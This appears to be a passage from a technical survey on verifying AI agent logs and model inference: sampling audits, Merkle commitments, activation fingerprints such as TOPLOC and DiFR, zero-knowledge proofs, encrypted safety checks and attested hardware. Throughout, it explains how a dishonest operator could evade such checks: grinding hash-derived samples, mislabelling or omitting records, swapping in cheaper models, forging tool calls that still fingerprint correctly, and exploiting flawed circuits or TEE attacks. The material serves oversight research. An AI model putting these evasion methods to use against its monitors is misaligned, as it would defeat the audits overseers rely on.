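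Sampling is much better at deterring operators who cheat routinely than those who falsify a single record. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a "covert adversary" who complies only when detection is likely. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its requests, 60 effective checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Penalties can make up for lower odds of detection, but only to a point. If a single false record had a 0.032% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to be more than 3,000 times the operator's gain to deter it.

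The formula also assumes that the false record is in the log and looks false when opened. An auditor cannot draw an action that the harness never recorded. The auditor can instead draw the sample from a second writer's log, such as the mail gateway's, and ask the operator for the matching entries. If the operator has left 0.1% of its emails out of its own log, 3,200 such checks would find at least one missing entry with the same 96% probability.

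### Drawing the sample after the seal

The operator has to commit to the log before the auditor draws the sample, for the same reason that the solver in SPEX has to send its filter first. Lim and Yong point out a subtler mistake, which is to compute the sample from the commitment itself by hashing it and reading the result as a list of positions. Designers often do this to save a round of messages, but it lets the operator commit to a log with false records, see which positions the hash selects, and try again with a slightly different log if the sample includes a false record.

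Each such attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2. Retrying would be just as easy with an agent log, because changing one record's salt changes the root and requires only about 25 new hashes. With 10,000 false records and 3,200 checks, about 4% of roots lead to a sample with no false records. The operator would therefore need 25 attempts on average, which a laptop could finish in a fraction of a second.

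The randomness therefore has to come from outside the operator's control. After recording the root, the auditor can send a fresh random number, or both sides can use a round they agreed on in advance from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. Lim and Yong add that the operator may register only one commitment per audit, since an operator with fifty registered roots could wait for the draw and then choose the one with the most favorable sample.

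The operator can still refuse to hand over records. If the auditor excuses every record that the operator reports as lost, a dishonest operator will report the false ones as lost. Honest operators sometimes really do lose records, so both sides should agree beforehand how many missing records count as a failed audit.

### Checking risky actions more often

An auditor is more likely to catch rare events if it checks some kinds of action more heavily. Suppose 10,000 of the fleet's 10 million daily actions are external emails with attachments, and the auditor spends half of its 3,200 checks on them. The chance of catching a single bad email rises from 0.03% to 16%. The other 1,600 checks would still have an 80% chance of catching 0.1% misreporting in the rest of the log. Opening all 10,000 emails would take 28 MB, or 37 minutes on the slow link.

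To do this, the auditor has to know what kind of action each record holds before opening it. The operator can leave the tool's name readable, as Agent Flight Recorder does, or build a separate tree for each tool. Either way, a dishonest operator could label an email as a file read, which would move it to the low-risk group that the auditor rarely checks. The auditor therefore has to check some records in that group at random, although these checks are unlikely to find the email if only one is mislabelled.

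Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, measured this trade-off for language models. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and tampering with some layers changes the answer far more than tampering with others. In their test, the cheating provider knew the auditor's policy, which mixed a fixed choice of the most sensitive layers with random choices:

| Audits that used the fixed choice | Attacks that escaped | Attacks that escaped and changed the output |
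|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 35.1% | 5.4% |
| 75% | 62.7% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 4.0% |

When the auditor always checked the same layers, the provider tampered with the others and escaped detection every time, but few of these attacks changed the output. An auditor of agents probably cannot count on undetected actions having so little effect, because a file read is usually harmless but a single one can expose a client's secrets.

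### Network taps around a data centre

Cankaya and Kryś's 3,200 checks are part of a plan for verifying international agreements on AI. An operator wants to show a rival country's inspectors that its data centre ran only the work it declared, without letting them read its customers' conversations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network taps as one of six possible layers of verification. The others include security features in chips and whistleblower programmes.

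The design by Cankaya and colleagues works like this:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway device.
2. The device hashes the content of the traffic, one group of packets at a time, and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
3. The operator stores the original traffic and notes which prompts and answers went into each hash.
4. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random.
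5. The operator sends the matching originals to a closed verification facility, which runs the model again, rebuilds the packets and compares their hash with the one the auditor holds.

In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 packets of the second, so the operator has to send both prompts to the facility. Larger groups of packets mean fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat for each check.

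Both the auditor and the operator have to trust the facility. In the "trusted cluster" that Baker and colleagues describe, the auditor supplies and secures the computers so that the operator cannot rig the results. The operator controls what information leaves the building, so the auditor can receive a verdict without taking away copies of the conversations.

#### How each side checks the other

The auditor would not trust a gateway built by the operator, because it might send false hashes, and the operator would not trust one built by the auditor, because it might send secrets along with the real hashes. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. A splitter divides the light in a fibre into two identical copies and contains no chip or software that anyone could tamper with.

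The auditor's hash processor sends its hashes down a dedicated fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy, which the operator can compare with hashes computed from its own traffic to confirm that nothing else is leaving. An operator-controlled device then forwards the hashes at regular intervals. A second splitter, after that device, lets the auditor's processor confirm that the operator has not altered them. Optical isolators keep either side from sending signals back through the splitter that supplies its copy.

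When the gateway needs random numbers, each side first commits to a number of its own. Both sides then reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can choose the result. The gateway also removes many ways to hide messages in ordinary traffic, but some covert channels remain.

#### Cost and readiness

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, would need at most 1,260 petabytes a year to store the originals. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The auditor would need 200 petabytes for hashes if the device hashed every packet separately, or 2 petabytes if it hashed packets in groups of 100.

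The design is a specification that nobody has tried in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran part of it as a Python simulation at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They point out that stock exchanges already use fast network taps and that a small demonstration with one server would be cheap. The closed facility does not exist yet either, and inspectors would have to make sure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

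Even a working version would leave some activity unobserved. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, misreporting of 0.1% corresponds to the output of about 100 GPUs. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification with external devices suits agreements in which a small share of undeclared activity would not matter much.

A tap like this would be a strong second writer for anything agents send out of the data centre, but like Sello's receipts, it would miss actions that stay inside.

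### Why ordinary hashes fail on a model's computation

The closed facility can match a hash only if rerunning the model gives exactly the same output, and often it does not. The same difficulty affects any auditor checking whether the model named in a log produced an action. The operator may log a carefully tested model but run a cheaper one. This matters in practice, since tests cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies offering the model Kimi K2 returned tool calls only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

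Honest runs differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the model's top choice for each word, and got 80 different outputs.

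*Hawkeye* (2026), which studies how to reproduce GPU computations exactly, notes that even a correct computation may not match an auditor's rerun bit for bit. When the results differ, their ordinary hashes do not match either, so SPEX rounds numbers before hashing them.

One solution is to reproduce the rounding. Cankaya found that repeated runs gave identical results once he fixed the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the way the work was divided between GPUs, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. The only exceptions were a few routines that add up partial results in whatever order they arrive. Most of these settings rarely change, so a provider would mainly have to add the batch size of each step to its logs. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the results of four types of NVIDIA GPU down to the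 last bit.

*Vosti* (2026) describes a system with machine-checked proofs that it performs the same operations in the same order whatever the batch size. In such deployments, ordinary hashes work and the auditor gets a pass or fail. But an auditor who doesn't know the provider's exact setup, or who wants to compare several providers, needs a digest that tolerates small differences.

### TOPLOC and the 128 largest values

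*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds such a digest from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer produces 4,096 activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Storing them all would take 262 KB for every 32 tokens.

TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest of 4,096 activations, because rounding affects large values least. Ong and colleagues checked this by comparing two runs on 2,000 prompts. A computer stores each activation as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The exponents matched in 99.5% of cases among the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096.

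The provider makes the digest in three steps:

1. After every 32 new tokens, it finds the 128 largest activations and their positions in the list.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each made up of a position and a value. It uses whole-number arithmetic, so this step adds no rounding errors.
3. It sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at 2 bytes each, and a 2-byte number that the auditor needs to evaluate it. The total is 258 bytes.

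The auditor runs the claimed model over the finished text, finds the 128 largest activations, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If the provider ran the same model, the results should be close to the activations the auditor computed. Because the auditor supplies the positions, the polynomial takes less space than a plain list of positions and values, which would take 768 bytes.

With 16-bit numbers, the auditor accepts the digest if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas differ only slightly. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs had at least 67 when Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as "Always praise tacos", and at least 125 when they used a different model. They report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after studying these errors. An auditor with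 other hardware should measure the gap between honest and altered runs again.

TOPLOC's digests are small compared with the activations but not with an action record. If each of the fleet's actions took 200 tokens of model output, the digests would add up to about 16 GB a day, nearly as much as the log. An operator on a low-bandwidth link would do better to store each digest with its record, commit to both, and send digests only for the records the auditor samples.

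### Activation-DiFR and random projections

Karvonen and colleagues shrink the activations differently. The provider and the auditor use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix *P*, which turns a list of several thousand numbers into perhaps 8 or 32. If *a* is the provider's list of activations and *â* the auditor's, they compute

*f* = *Pa* and *f̂* = *Pâ*,

and the auditor measures the distance between *f* and *f̂*. By a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances. Lists that differ only by rounding stay close together, and lists from different models usually stay far apart. The auditor sets the threshold by measuring honest runs in advance.

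Karvonen and colleagues tested this method, Activation-DiFR, on three models with about a million tokens for each of nine setups. Some setups were honest but used different GPUs or software, and others contained a deliberate fault. One fault was 4-bit quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and usually makes the model somewhat worse. The researchers scored detection by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and considered only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

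Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, though the noisiest model needed about four. A subtler fault, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took up to 20 tokens to detect on that model. The method needed 25% to 75% less communication than earlier methods for the same accuracy.

These savings depend heavily on the hardware. Activation-DiFR needed 0.3 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit fault with an AUC of 0.999 for Llama 3.1 8B, and TOPLOC needed 0.6. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an older type of GPU than the auditor used, the two methods needed 7 and 32 bytes, respectively. At 0.3 bytes per token, the fleet would send about 0.6 GB a day, a little over half of what the slow link can carry.

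### TensorCommitments and checks without a GPU

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR require the auditor to run the whole model, which takes expensive hardware. TensorCommitments avoids this by applying commit-then-sample to the model's activations. The provider commits to the activations of every layer. The auditor then picks some layers and asks the provider to open a few entries, along with the numbers used to compute them. The auditor recomputes those entries using the model's published weights and accepts small rounding differences.

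For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Baser and colleagues report that the commitment added 0.97% to the provider's computing time. The check took 12 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the original run's time, and needed no GPU. Across the attacks they tested, TensorCommitments detected 96.02% and TOPLOC detected 82.59%.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of attacks. Baser and colleagues designed several of them to leave the last layer's largest values almost unchanged, the best way to evade TOPLOC. On the attacks from TOPLOC's own paper, the two methods did about equally well. Thresholds also matter. TOPLOC caught only 62% of providers that used 4-bit weights in Baser and colleagues' test, while Karvonen and colleagues found it nearly perfect at that task, probably because they fitted a new threshold for each comparison instead of using TOPLOC's fixed ones. Baser and colleagues did not compare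 their method with Activation-DiFR.

Unlike the other two, TensorCommitments needs someone to generate its public parameters from secret numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge openings. Its guarantee is also statistical, since an auditor can miss tampering in a layer they did not pick.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary Merkle tree for a similar purpose and show why the choice of sample matters. They first considered checking single neurons at random, but another model's activations often differ noticeably from the claimed model's only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer tends to pass. They therefore follow a random path from the output back to the input and check one neuron in each layer. In their experiments, this always exposed a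 model that behaved very differently from the claimed one. Creating the proof takes milliseconds, whereas full cryptographic proofs take minutes.

### What a matching fingerprint fails to prove

A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model produces these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a provider could write any text, run the claimed model over it, and send a valid fingerprint. An operator could therefore invent a call that emails a file to a newspaper, add it to the transcript as the model's reply, and obtain a matching fingerprint.

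A provider could also save money by letting a small model write the answer and using the large one only to read it and compute the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheating provider gains little, because it has to run the correct model anyway. But they also note that reading a finished text is often three to five times faster than writing it, so the provider would still gain something.

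The second method, Token-DiFR, closes much of this gap. A model normally picks each token partly at random. If the provider uses a random seed that the auditor knows, the auditor can repeat the choice and see whether the model would have picked the same token. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The provider sends nothing beyond the text, but the auditor needs more text, about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. For a short tool call, the auditor would have to combine many actions, and the result would describe the provider's general behaviour more than any single call.

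Both DiFR methods also require the model's weights. An outsider can check an openly published model, but to check a closed one, the auditor would need the company's cooperation or a facility like the one for the data centre. An auditor who sends test requests instead has to make them look like ordinary traffic. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could run the correct model only for requests with randomness switched off, which are the easiest to check, and use a cheaper model for the rest.

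An audit can also miss small changes. Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt edits or slight retraining of a model to be much harder to detect than a switch to a different model.

For an agent, the fingerprint covers only the model's part of the work, so it can't show whether the harness carried out the call or whether the information in the prompt was true. An auditor who replayed the model on the falsified test results from *Hearsay* would get a match, because the model did receive those results.

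## Proving a property of the record without showing it

An auditor who samples 3,200 of the fleet's records reads 3,200 real emails, file names and payments, most of which have nothing to do with wrongdoing. A zero-knowledge proof could protect the privacy of the people in those records. It is data that lets an operator convince an auditor that a statement about hidden records is true while revealing practically nothing else.

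The proof can cover all 10 million records in the fleet's daily log, so a single forbidden payment would make the claim false. A sample of 3,200 records would almost certainly miss that payment. The auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's software or a closed facility, and a second auditor can check the same proof years later.

### No payment above the limit

Suppose a firm forbids its agents to pay more than $1,000 at a time. The operator has published the Merkle root of the day's log and wants to show that no payment in it broke the rule. The proof has these parts:

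| Part | In this example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public input | The Merkle root, the number of records and the $1,000 limit | Everyone |
| Hidden input | The 10 million records and their salts | The operator |
| Circuit | Equations that all hold only if the statement is true | Everyone |
| Proof | Evidence that the operator knows a hidden input that satisfies the circuit | Everyone |

The circuit does the following:

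1. It hashes each record with its salt to get the leaves of the tree.
2. It hashes the leaves in pairs up to the top and requires the result to equal the public root.
3. For each record whose tool is a payment, it requires the amount to be at most $1,000.

Without the first two steps, the operator could prove the claim about some other, cleaner log.

A circuit can only add and multiply whole numbers, and the numbers wrap around at a large prime *p*, like the hours on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which *p* is 2,130,706,433. To check that a payment is at most the limit, the circuit has to express "at most" through addition and multiplication. One way is to require that the limit minus the amount, in cents, fits into 17 bits, which can hold any number up to 131,071. The operator supplies the bits, and for each bit *b* the circuit checks that *b* × (*b* − 1) =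 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. If the limit is $1,000, the difference for a $900 payment is 10,000, which fits. For a $1,100 payment it is −10,000, which wraps around to 2,130,696,433 and needs 31 bits, so the operator cannot complete the proof.

The operator encodes all the values in the circuit as polynomials and commits to them. The auditor then tests the equations at random points instead of evaluating them record by record. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the auditor draws from about 2^124 possible points, as in Sable, a false statement has almost no chance of passing. In practice, a hash of the commitments usually replaces the auditor's random choice, so the operator can send everything in one message. To keep the tested values from revealing anything, the operator mixes random numbers into the polynomials.

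The auditor then checks that the proof is valid for the agreed circuit, that the limit is right, and that the root is the one the operator published on the day.

Most of the work is hashing. With the hash function BLAKE3, each 2,000-byte record takes about 34 basic hashing steps, including its share of the tree. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds of GPU time to prove one such step, so proving the hashing for a day of the fleet's records would take about 16 minutes of GPU time. This excludes committing to the values, reading the amount out of each record and adding the random numbers, so the total could be several times higher, which would still be practical for a daily audit.

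### Proving that an entry is absent

An operator can prove that an item is missing from a log without a general-purpose circuit by sorting the leaves of the Merkle tree. Suppose the fleet's recipients, in alphabetical order, are Adams, Chen, Lopez and Smith, and the auditor asks whether any agent emailed Baker. The operator opens the first two leaves with ordinary inclusion proofs. Adams and Chen are next to each other, and Baker would have to come between them, so Baker isn't in the tree. With 10 million leaves, this takes about 1.6 KB.

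The proof reveals two recipients the auditor didn't ask about. It also fails if the operator put the leaves out of order, for example with Baker after Smith. A zero-knowledge proof can fix both problems. It shows once that every leaf is larger than the one before it, then shows that two suitable neighbours exist without naming them.

A sparse Merkle tree avoids the sorting problem by giving every possible item a fixed place. It has one leaf for each of the 2^256 possible hashes, and nearly all of them are empty. Nobody has to store the whole tree, because an empty branch of a given height always has the same hash. The auditor hashes Baker's address to find its place, and the operator supplies the hashes on the path from there to the root. If the leaf is empty, Baker isn't in the tree. Only about 24 of the 256 hashes along the path belong to branches that contain anything, so the proof is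 around 800 bytes.

Unlike a Bloom filter, neither tree gives false positives. But the auditor has to tell the operator which address is under suspicion, and the operator has to cooperate. The operator could also leave Baker out of the sorted or sparse tree while keeping the email in the main log. A circuit can rule this out by taking the roots of the main log and the other tree as public inputs and checking that both contain the same recipients.

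### Only what the operator committed

All of these proofs apply only to the records committed to by the root, and they can't show that those records are complete or accurate. If the harness never recorded a $9,000 payment, or recorded it as $900, the operator can still produce a valid proof that no payment exceeded $1,000. An auditor may easily mistake a proof about all 10 million records for a proof about everything the agents did.

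A second writer, such as the operator's bank, can help here without giving up privacy. If the bank signs a Merkle root of the account statement, the circuit can take that root as another public input and require every payment on the statement to match a log entry. The operator already has its statements, so it can build this proof itself, and the auditor sees neither the log nor the statement.

### Proving that a model computed an output

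An auditor may also want proof that a particular model wrote a tool call. Proving this is a much bigger task than checking a log, because the circuit has to reproduce the model's arithmetic. For one 16,384-token sequence run through Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg counts about 600 billion values to commit to and 700 billion table lookups.

The extra work provides two things that a fingerprint such as TOPLOC cannot. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, and a proof that includes the choice of each token shows that the model would have written the text, rather than merely read it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes another use, exposing an attacker who tampers with the model's reply before it reaches the user.

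zkLLM was the leading system in 2024. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that it took roughly 15 minutes to produce a proof for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 2,048 tokens of input, while ordinary inference took less than 0.1 seconds per token. Anchuri and colleagues report a proving time of 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter version.

By late 2026, several teams had proved larger models or longer texts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes a system that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, presents an independent researcher's design with a similar name and a different method. The table sets them beside zkLLM, Sable and the sampled proofs from Lim and Yong:

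| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Whole computation | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | All 47 chunks, up to 8 tokens | 1,256 s | 27 MB | 18 s | No |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 chunks, up to 8 tokens | 1,259 s | 4.6 MB | 46 s | No |
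| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 153 random checks on one reply | 450 s | 8.4 MB | 11 s | By design, but part of the privacy proof is unfinished |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens, of which it checks one as the model's choice | About 9 s each, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens, including every choice of token | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

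The times in these rows are not a ranking because they were measured on different hardware, and Lim and Yong made their proofs on ordinary processors. The 1,259 seconds of proving for the 70-billion-parameter run also exclude the 13.5 hours the machine first spent computing the model's answer in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires.

That arithmetic is a problem for most of these systems. A normal provider runs its model with rounded decimals, but the proof covers a whole-number version that sometimes answers differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the quality seems acceptable. But the provider has to serve customers the whole-number version, because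 it may be unable to prove an honest answer that came from the original.

Song's design leaves the serving software almost unchanged. The provider records the model's intermediate values, commits to them, and then receives a random seed that selects which blocks of computation to check. The circuit recomputes each selected block from its committed inputs and accepts the recorded output if it differs from the recomputed one by no more than rounding could cause. In a test with a smaller sample, the verifier accepted an honest reply and rejected all 13 attacks, including a model with secretly reduced precision and a reply with skipped layers.

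The guarantee is loose, however, because at the default thresholds a provider may skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song reasons that realistic ways of saving money affect nearly every block. That may be true for providers, but an agent's operator could do serious damage by changing one account number in a tool call. With the thresholds lowered to 10%, the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work and still would not protect against a change to a single digit. Song also ran a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six random checks.

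FlashProve has a related gap because each proof, by default, checks only the token that follows the text, as Solberg points out. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply with a looser test. An auditor would want every token of a tool call checked, as in Sable.

Proving every action would be very expensive. If each of the fleet's 10 million daily actions fit in 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would need about 1,080 high-end GPUs running continuously. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof, Sable would cost $640,000 a day. The operator could instead commit to every action and prove only the 3,200 that the auditor draws, which would cost about $205.

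Even then, like a fingerprint, the proof covers only the model's part of the work.

### Computing on encrypted records

Another way to protect the records is to let the auditor compute on them without being able to read them. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer, which only the key's owner can decrypt. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), both this method and splitting the computation among several parties add significant overhead.

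Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, apply it to agents. Their example is an office agent that may read internal prices but should send a customer only the public version of a quotation. An outside safety company could judge whether an email goes too far, but it would need to see the instructions, the recipient and the content. Their system, SealCall, works like this:

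1. Before a tool call runs, a controller on the user's side turns the task, the proposed call and the relevant history into a list of numbers, 256 in the main speed test.
2. It encrypts the list and sends it to the auditor.
3. The auditor's server computes how similar the list is to each of 16 encrypted examples of unsafe calls.
4. The controller decrypts the 16 results and blocks the call if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

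Each scoring with encryption took 0.176 seconds, and in all 760 comparisons the decision was the same as without encryption. Including the time to prepare the numbers, the average was 0.66 seconds, not counting network time.

The judgement itself was weaker. On 1,252 recorded calls, SealCall reached an F1 score of 0.840, where 1 would mean that it caught every unsafe call and blocked no safe ones. It wrongly blocked 11% of the safe calls. Luo and colleagues also wrote 80 sets of four cases in which the call stayed the same and only the authorisation changed, for example who was allowed to receive the email. SealCall did not get all four right in any set. With the threshold set to limit false alarms, a simple classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846, against 0.812 for SealCall. SealCall's judgements may therefore depend heavily on which tools tend to appear in unsafe examples.

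SealCall also relies on parties that an outside auditor may not trust. The controller sees everything in plain text, holds the key and makes the final decision, so an auditor who suspects whoever runs the controller gains nothing from SealCall. The user, in turn, has to trust the auditor's server, because a dishonest one could return a false score. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a proof of correct computation for that case.

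The system would also be poorly suited to a slow link. One check exchanges about 460 KB, roughly 230 times the size of the record, and would take 37 seconds on the remote site's connection.

### Trusting the chip

Attested hardware requires far less computation. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the chip hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. An auditor who checks this signature learns which program is running.

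Song cites tests on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in which the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with one at a time. Proving inference takes something like 40 to 100 times as much computation as running it alone.

Hardware can also help show that a log is complete, which no proof over the log alone can do. If an operator runs its harness in the protected area, the auditor can inspect the harness's code to check that it records every tool call, and confirm that this exact code ran. The auditor would still need to know that the agent had no way to act outside the harness.

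But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through things like timing or memory traffic. Such chips have a poor security record. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to extract signing keys from Intel's SGX, an early protected area, and could then forge attestations. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack obtained signing keys from newer servers using a device that cost under $1,000 to build and was attached to the memory connection.

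The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the machine. This requirement reassures an operator worried about remote intruders much more than an auditor worried about the operator, who may own the building. Attested hardware is therefore probably most useful to an auditor when an independent cloud company houses the machines.

### Whether the proofs are worth it

The usual objection to zero-knowledge proofs is that they take too much computation. This is still a good objection for model inference, but it is weakening quickly. Solberg reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM. Packing requests together also helps, as Lim and Yong proved twelve short requests in 182 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one. Song proposes proving at most 1% of responses. Proving a response costs about 103 times as much as running inference, so this would roughly double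 a provider's computing bill. These figures don't matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether payments stayed under a limit, because that proof doesn't involve the model.

A harder problem is that many rules can't be written as equations. There is no circuit for "act in the client's interest" or "do not disclose anything confidential". Supporters can reply that much of compliance is simpler, because limits, lists of approved recipients, required grants and deadlines are all comparisons between fields. For vaguer rules, an operator could put a classifier inside the circuit and prove that every email scored below a threshold. The proof would then be only as good as the classifier, and SealCall's results suggest that the classifier may not be very good.

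The most serious objection for auditors is that the circuit itself may be wrong. The payment circuit above mistakenly accepts a payment of $21,307,000 as being under $1,000. The limit minus the amount is −2,130,600,000 cents, which wraps around to 106,433, and that fits into 17 bits. Requiring the amount itself to fit into 17 bits as well fixes the mistake. Solberg devotes a large part of Sable's design to preventing such errors, with bounds that keep every number below *p*.

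Other gaps are harder to see. Lim and Yong acknowledge that some of their circuit's checks accept a range of values, and that nobody has shown every value in the range gives the same output. They and Song also describe the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider with secret weights sets most of them to zero. The proof is still valid, but the model does very little computation.

An auditor who checks a proof learns only that the circuit accepted the log, and sees none of the records that sampling would open. A faulty circuit can therefore go on accepting bad logs indefinitely.

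The best response is to have a computer check the mathematics. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that their protocol is sound and hides what it should. They also wrote a second, slower verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this kind of work found a real error in one of the company's protocols, which was described in 30 pages of dense mathematics and had a slightly weaker privacy guarantee than claimed. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code all match. Someone also still has to check that the Lean statements express the intended properties.

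A circuit for a log rule is much smaller than one for a language model, so a careful reviewer can read all of it. The auditor can also test it on invented logs that break the rule, including logs with payments of $1,000.01 and $21,307,000. If the operator also opens a few hundred random records alongside the proof, the auditor might notice problems that the circuit doesn't check for.

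## How the designs compare on a narrow link

The remote site's 100-kilobit link can carry about 1.08 GB a day, and the fleet of 1,000 agents produces 20 GB of records. Every design except sending the full log would fit, but some leave much more to send when somebody asks a question.

| Design | Sent each day | Time on the slow link | Sent later, when challenged | Operator must keep | What the auditor can check |
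|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 20 GB | 18.5 days | Nothing | Nothing | Edits, presence, absence |
| One 32-byte hash per record | 320 MB | 7 hours | 2 KB per record | 20 GB | Edits and presence; absence if the auditor can recompute the hashes |
| Bloom filter, one error in a million | 36 MB | 48 minutes | 3 KB per match, if there is also a Merkle root | 20 GB | Absence; presence with rare errors |
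| Bloom filter, 1% errors | 12 MB | 16 minutes | 3 KB per match, if there is also a Merkle root | 20 GB | Absence; presence with some errors |
| Merkle root and 3,200 random records | 9 MB | 12 minutes | 3 KB per further record | 20 GB | Edits and presence |
| Merkle root | 32 bytes | 3 milliseconds | 3 KB per record, or 20 GB for a full search | 20 GB | Edits and presence |

Edits, presence and absence correspond to the first three audit questions, but the answers cover only the log's contents. No design in the table answers the fourth, completeness, so an email's absence from the log doesn't prove that no agent sent it. A filter alone reveals edits only to the fields used to build it.

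Real records may be larger than 2,000 bytes. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record that includes the agent's stated reasons for each step, and estimates 25 to 130 KB for a ten-step investigation. At that size the fleet would produce 25 to 130 GB a day, and sending one day's records would take 23 days to four months. The hashes, filters and root would stay the same size.

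### What a small digest postpones

A Merkle root saves traffic because auditors never open most records. It uses less bandwidth than the 1% filter until the auditor opens about 4,300 records from the same day.

Some questions require far more data if the auditor has only a root. Suppose a client wants to know whether any agent emailed one of 200 journalists. With the 1% filter, the auditor can look up all 200 addresses without contacting the operator. If no agent emailed any of them, about 198 will come back as "certainly absent" and about two as "possibly present". With only a root, the operator has to do the search, and the auditor must transfer all 20 GB to check the answer unless the operator prepared a sorted tree or can produce a zero-knowledge proof.

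Sending both a root and a filter is probably the best choice on this link. Even the filter with a one-in-a-million error rate uses only about 3% of the link's daily capacity, so saving half an hour of transmission is little reason to accept a 1% error rate.

The postponed traffic doesn't have to use the same link, either. A day's records fit on a memory stick, and a courier who takes two days would deliver them more than two weeks sooner than the link would.

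### Keeping the originals

All of this depends on the operator still having the records when the auditor asks for them. To ensure this, Bindschaedler and colleagues call for a separate agreement between the operator and its business partners or a regulator on where to store the payloads and when to disclose them.

Software may delete the original records long before an audit. Unless somebody marks a record to keep, Vispute and Kadam's recorder deletes it by default after 14 days or once it falls outside the most recent 50, apparently counted in investigations. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day in ten-step investigations would reach the limit of 50 in 72 minutes.

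Storage costs hardly justify deleting records this quickly. The fleet produces 7.3 TB a year, which would take about €130 of hard drives to store at the prices in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for a data centre.

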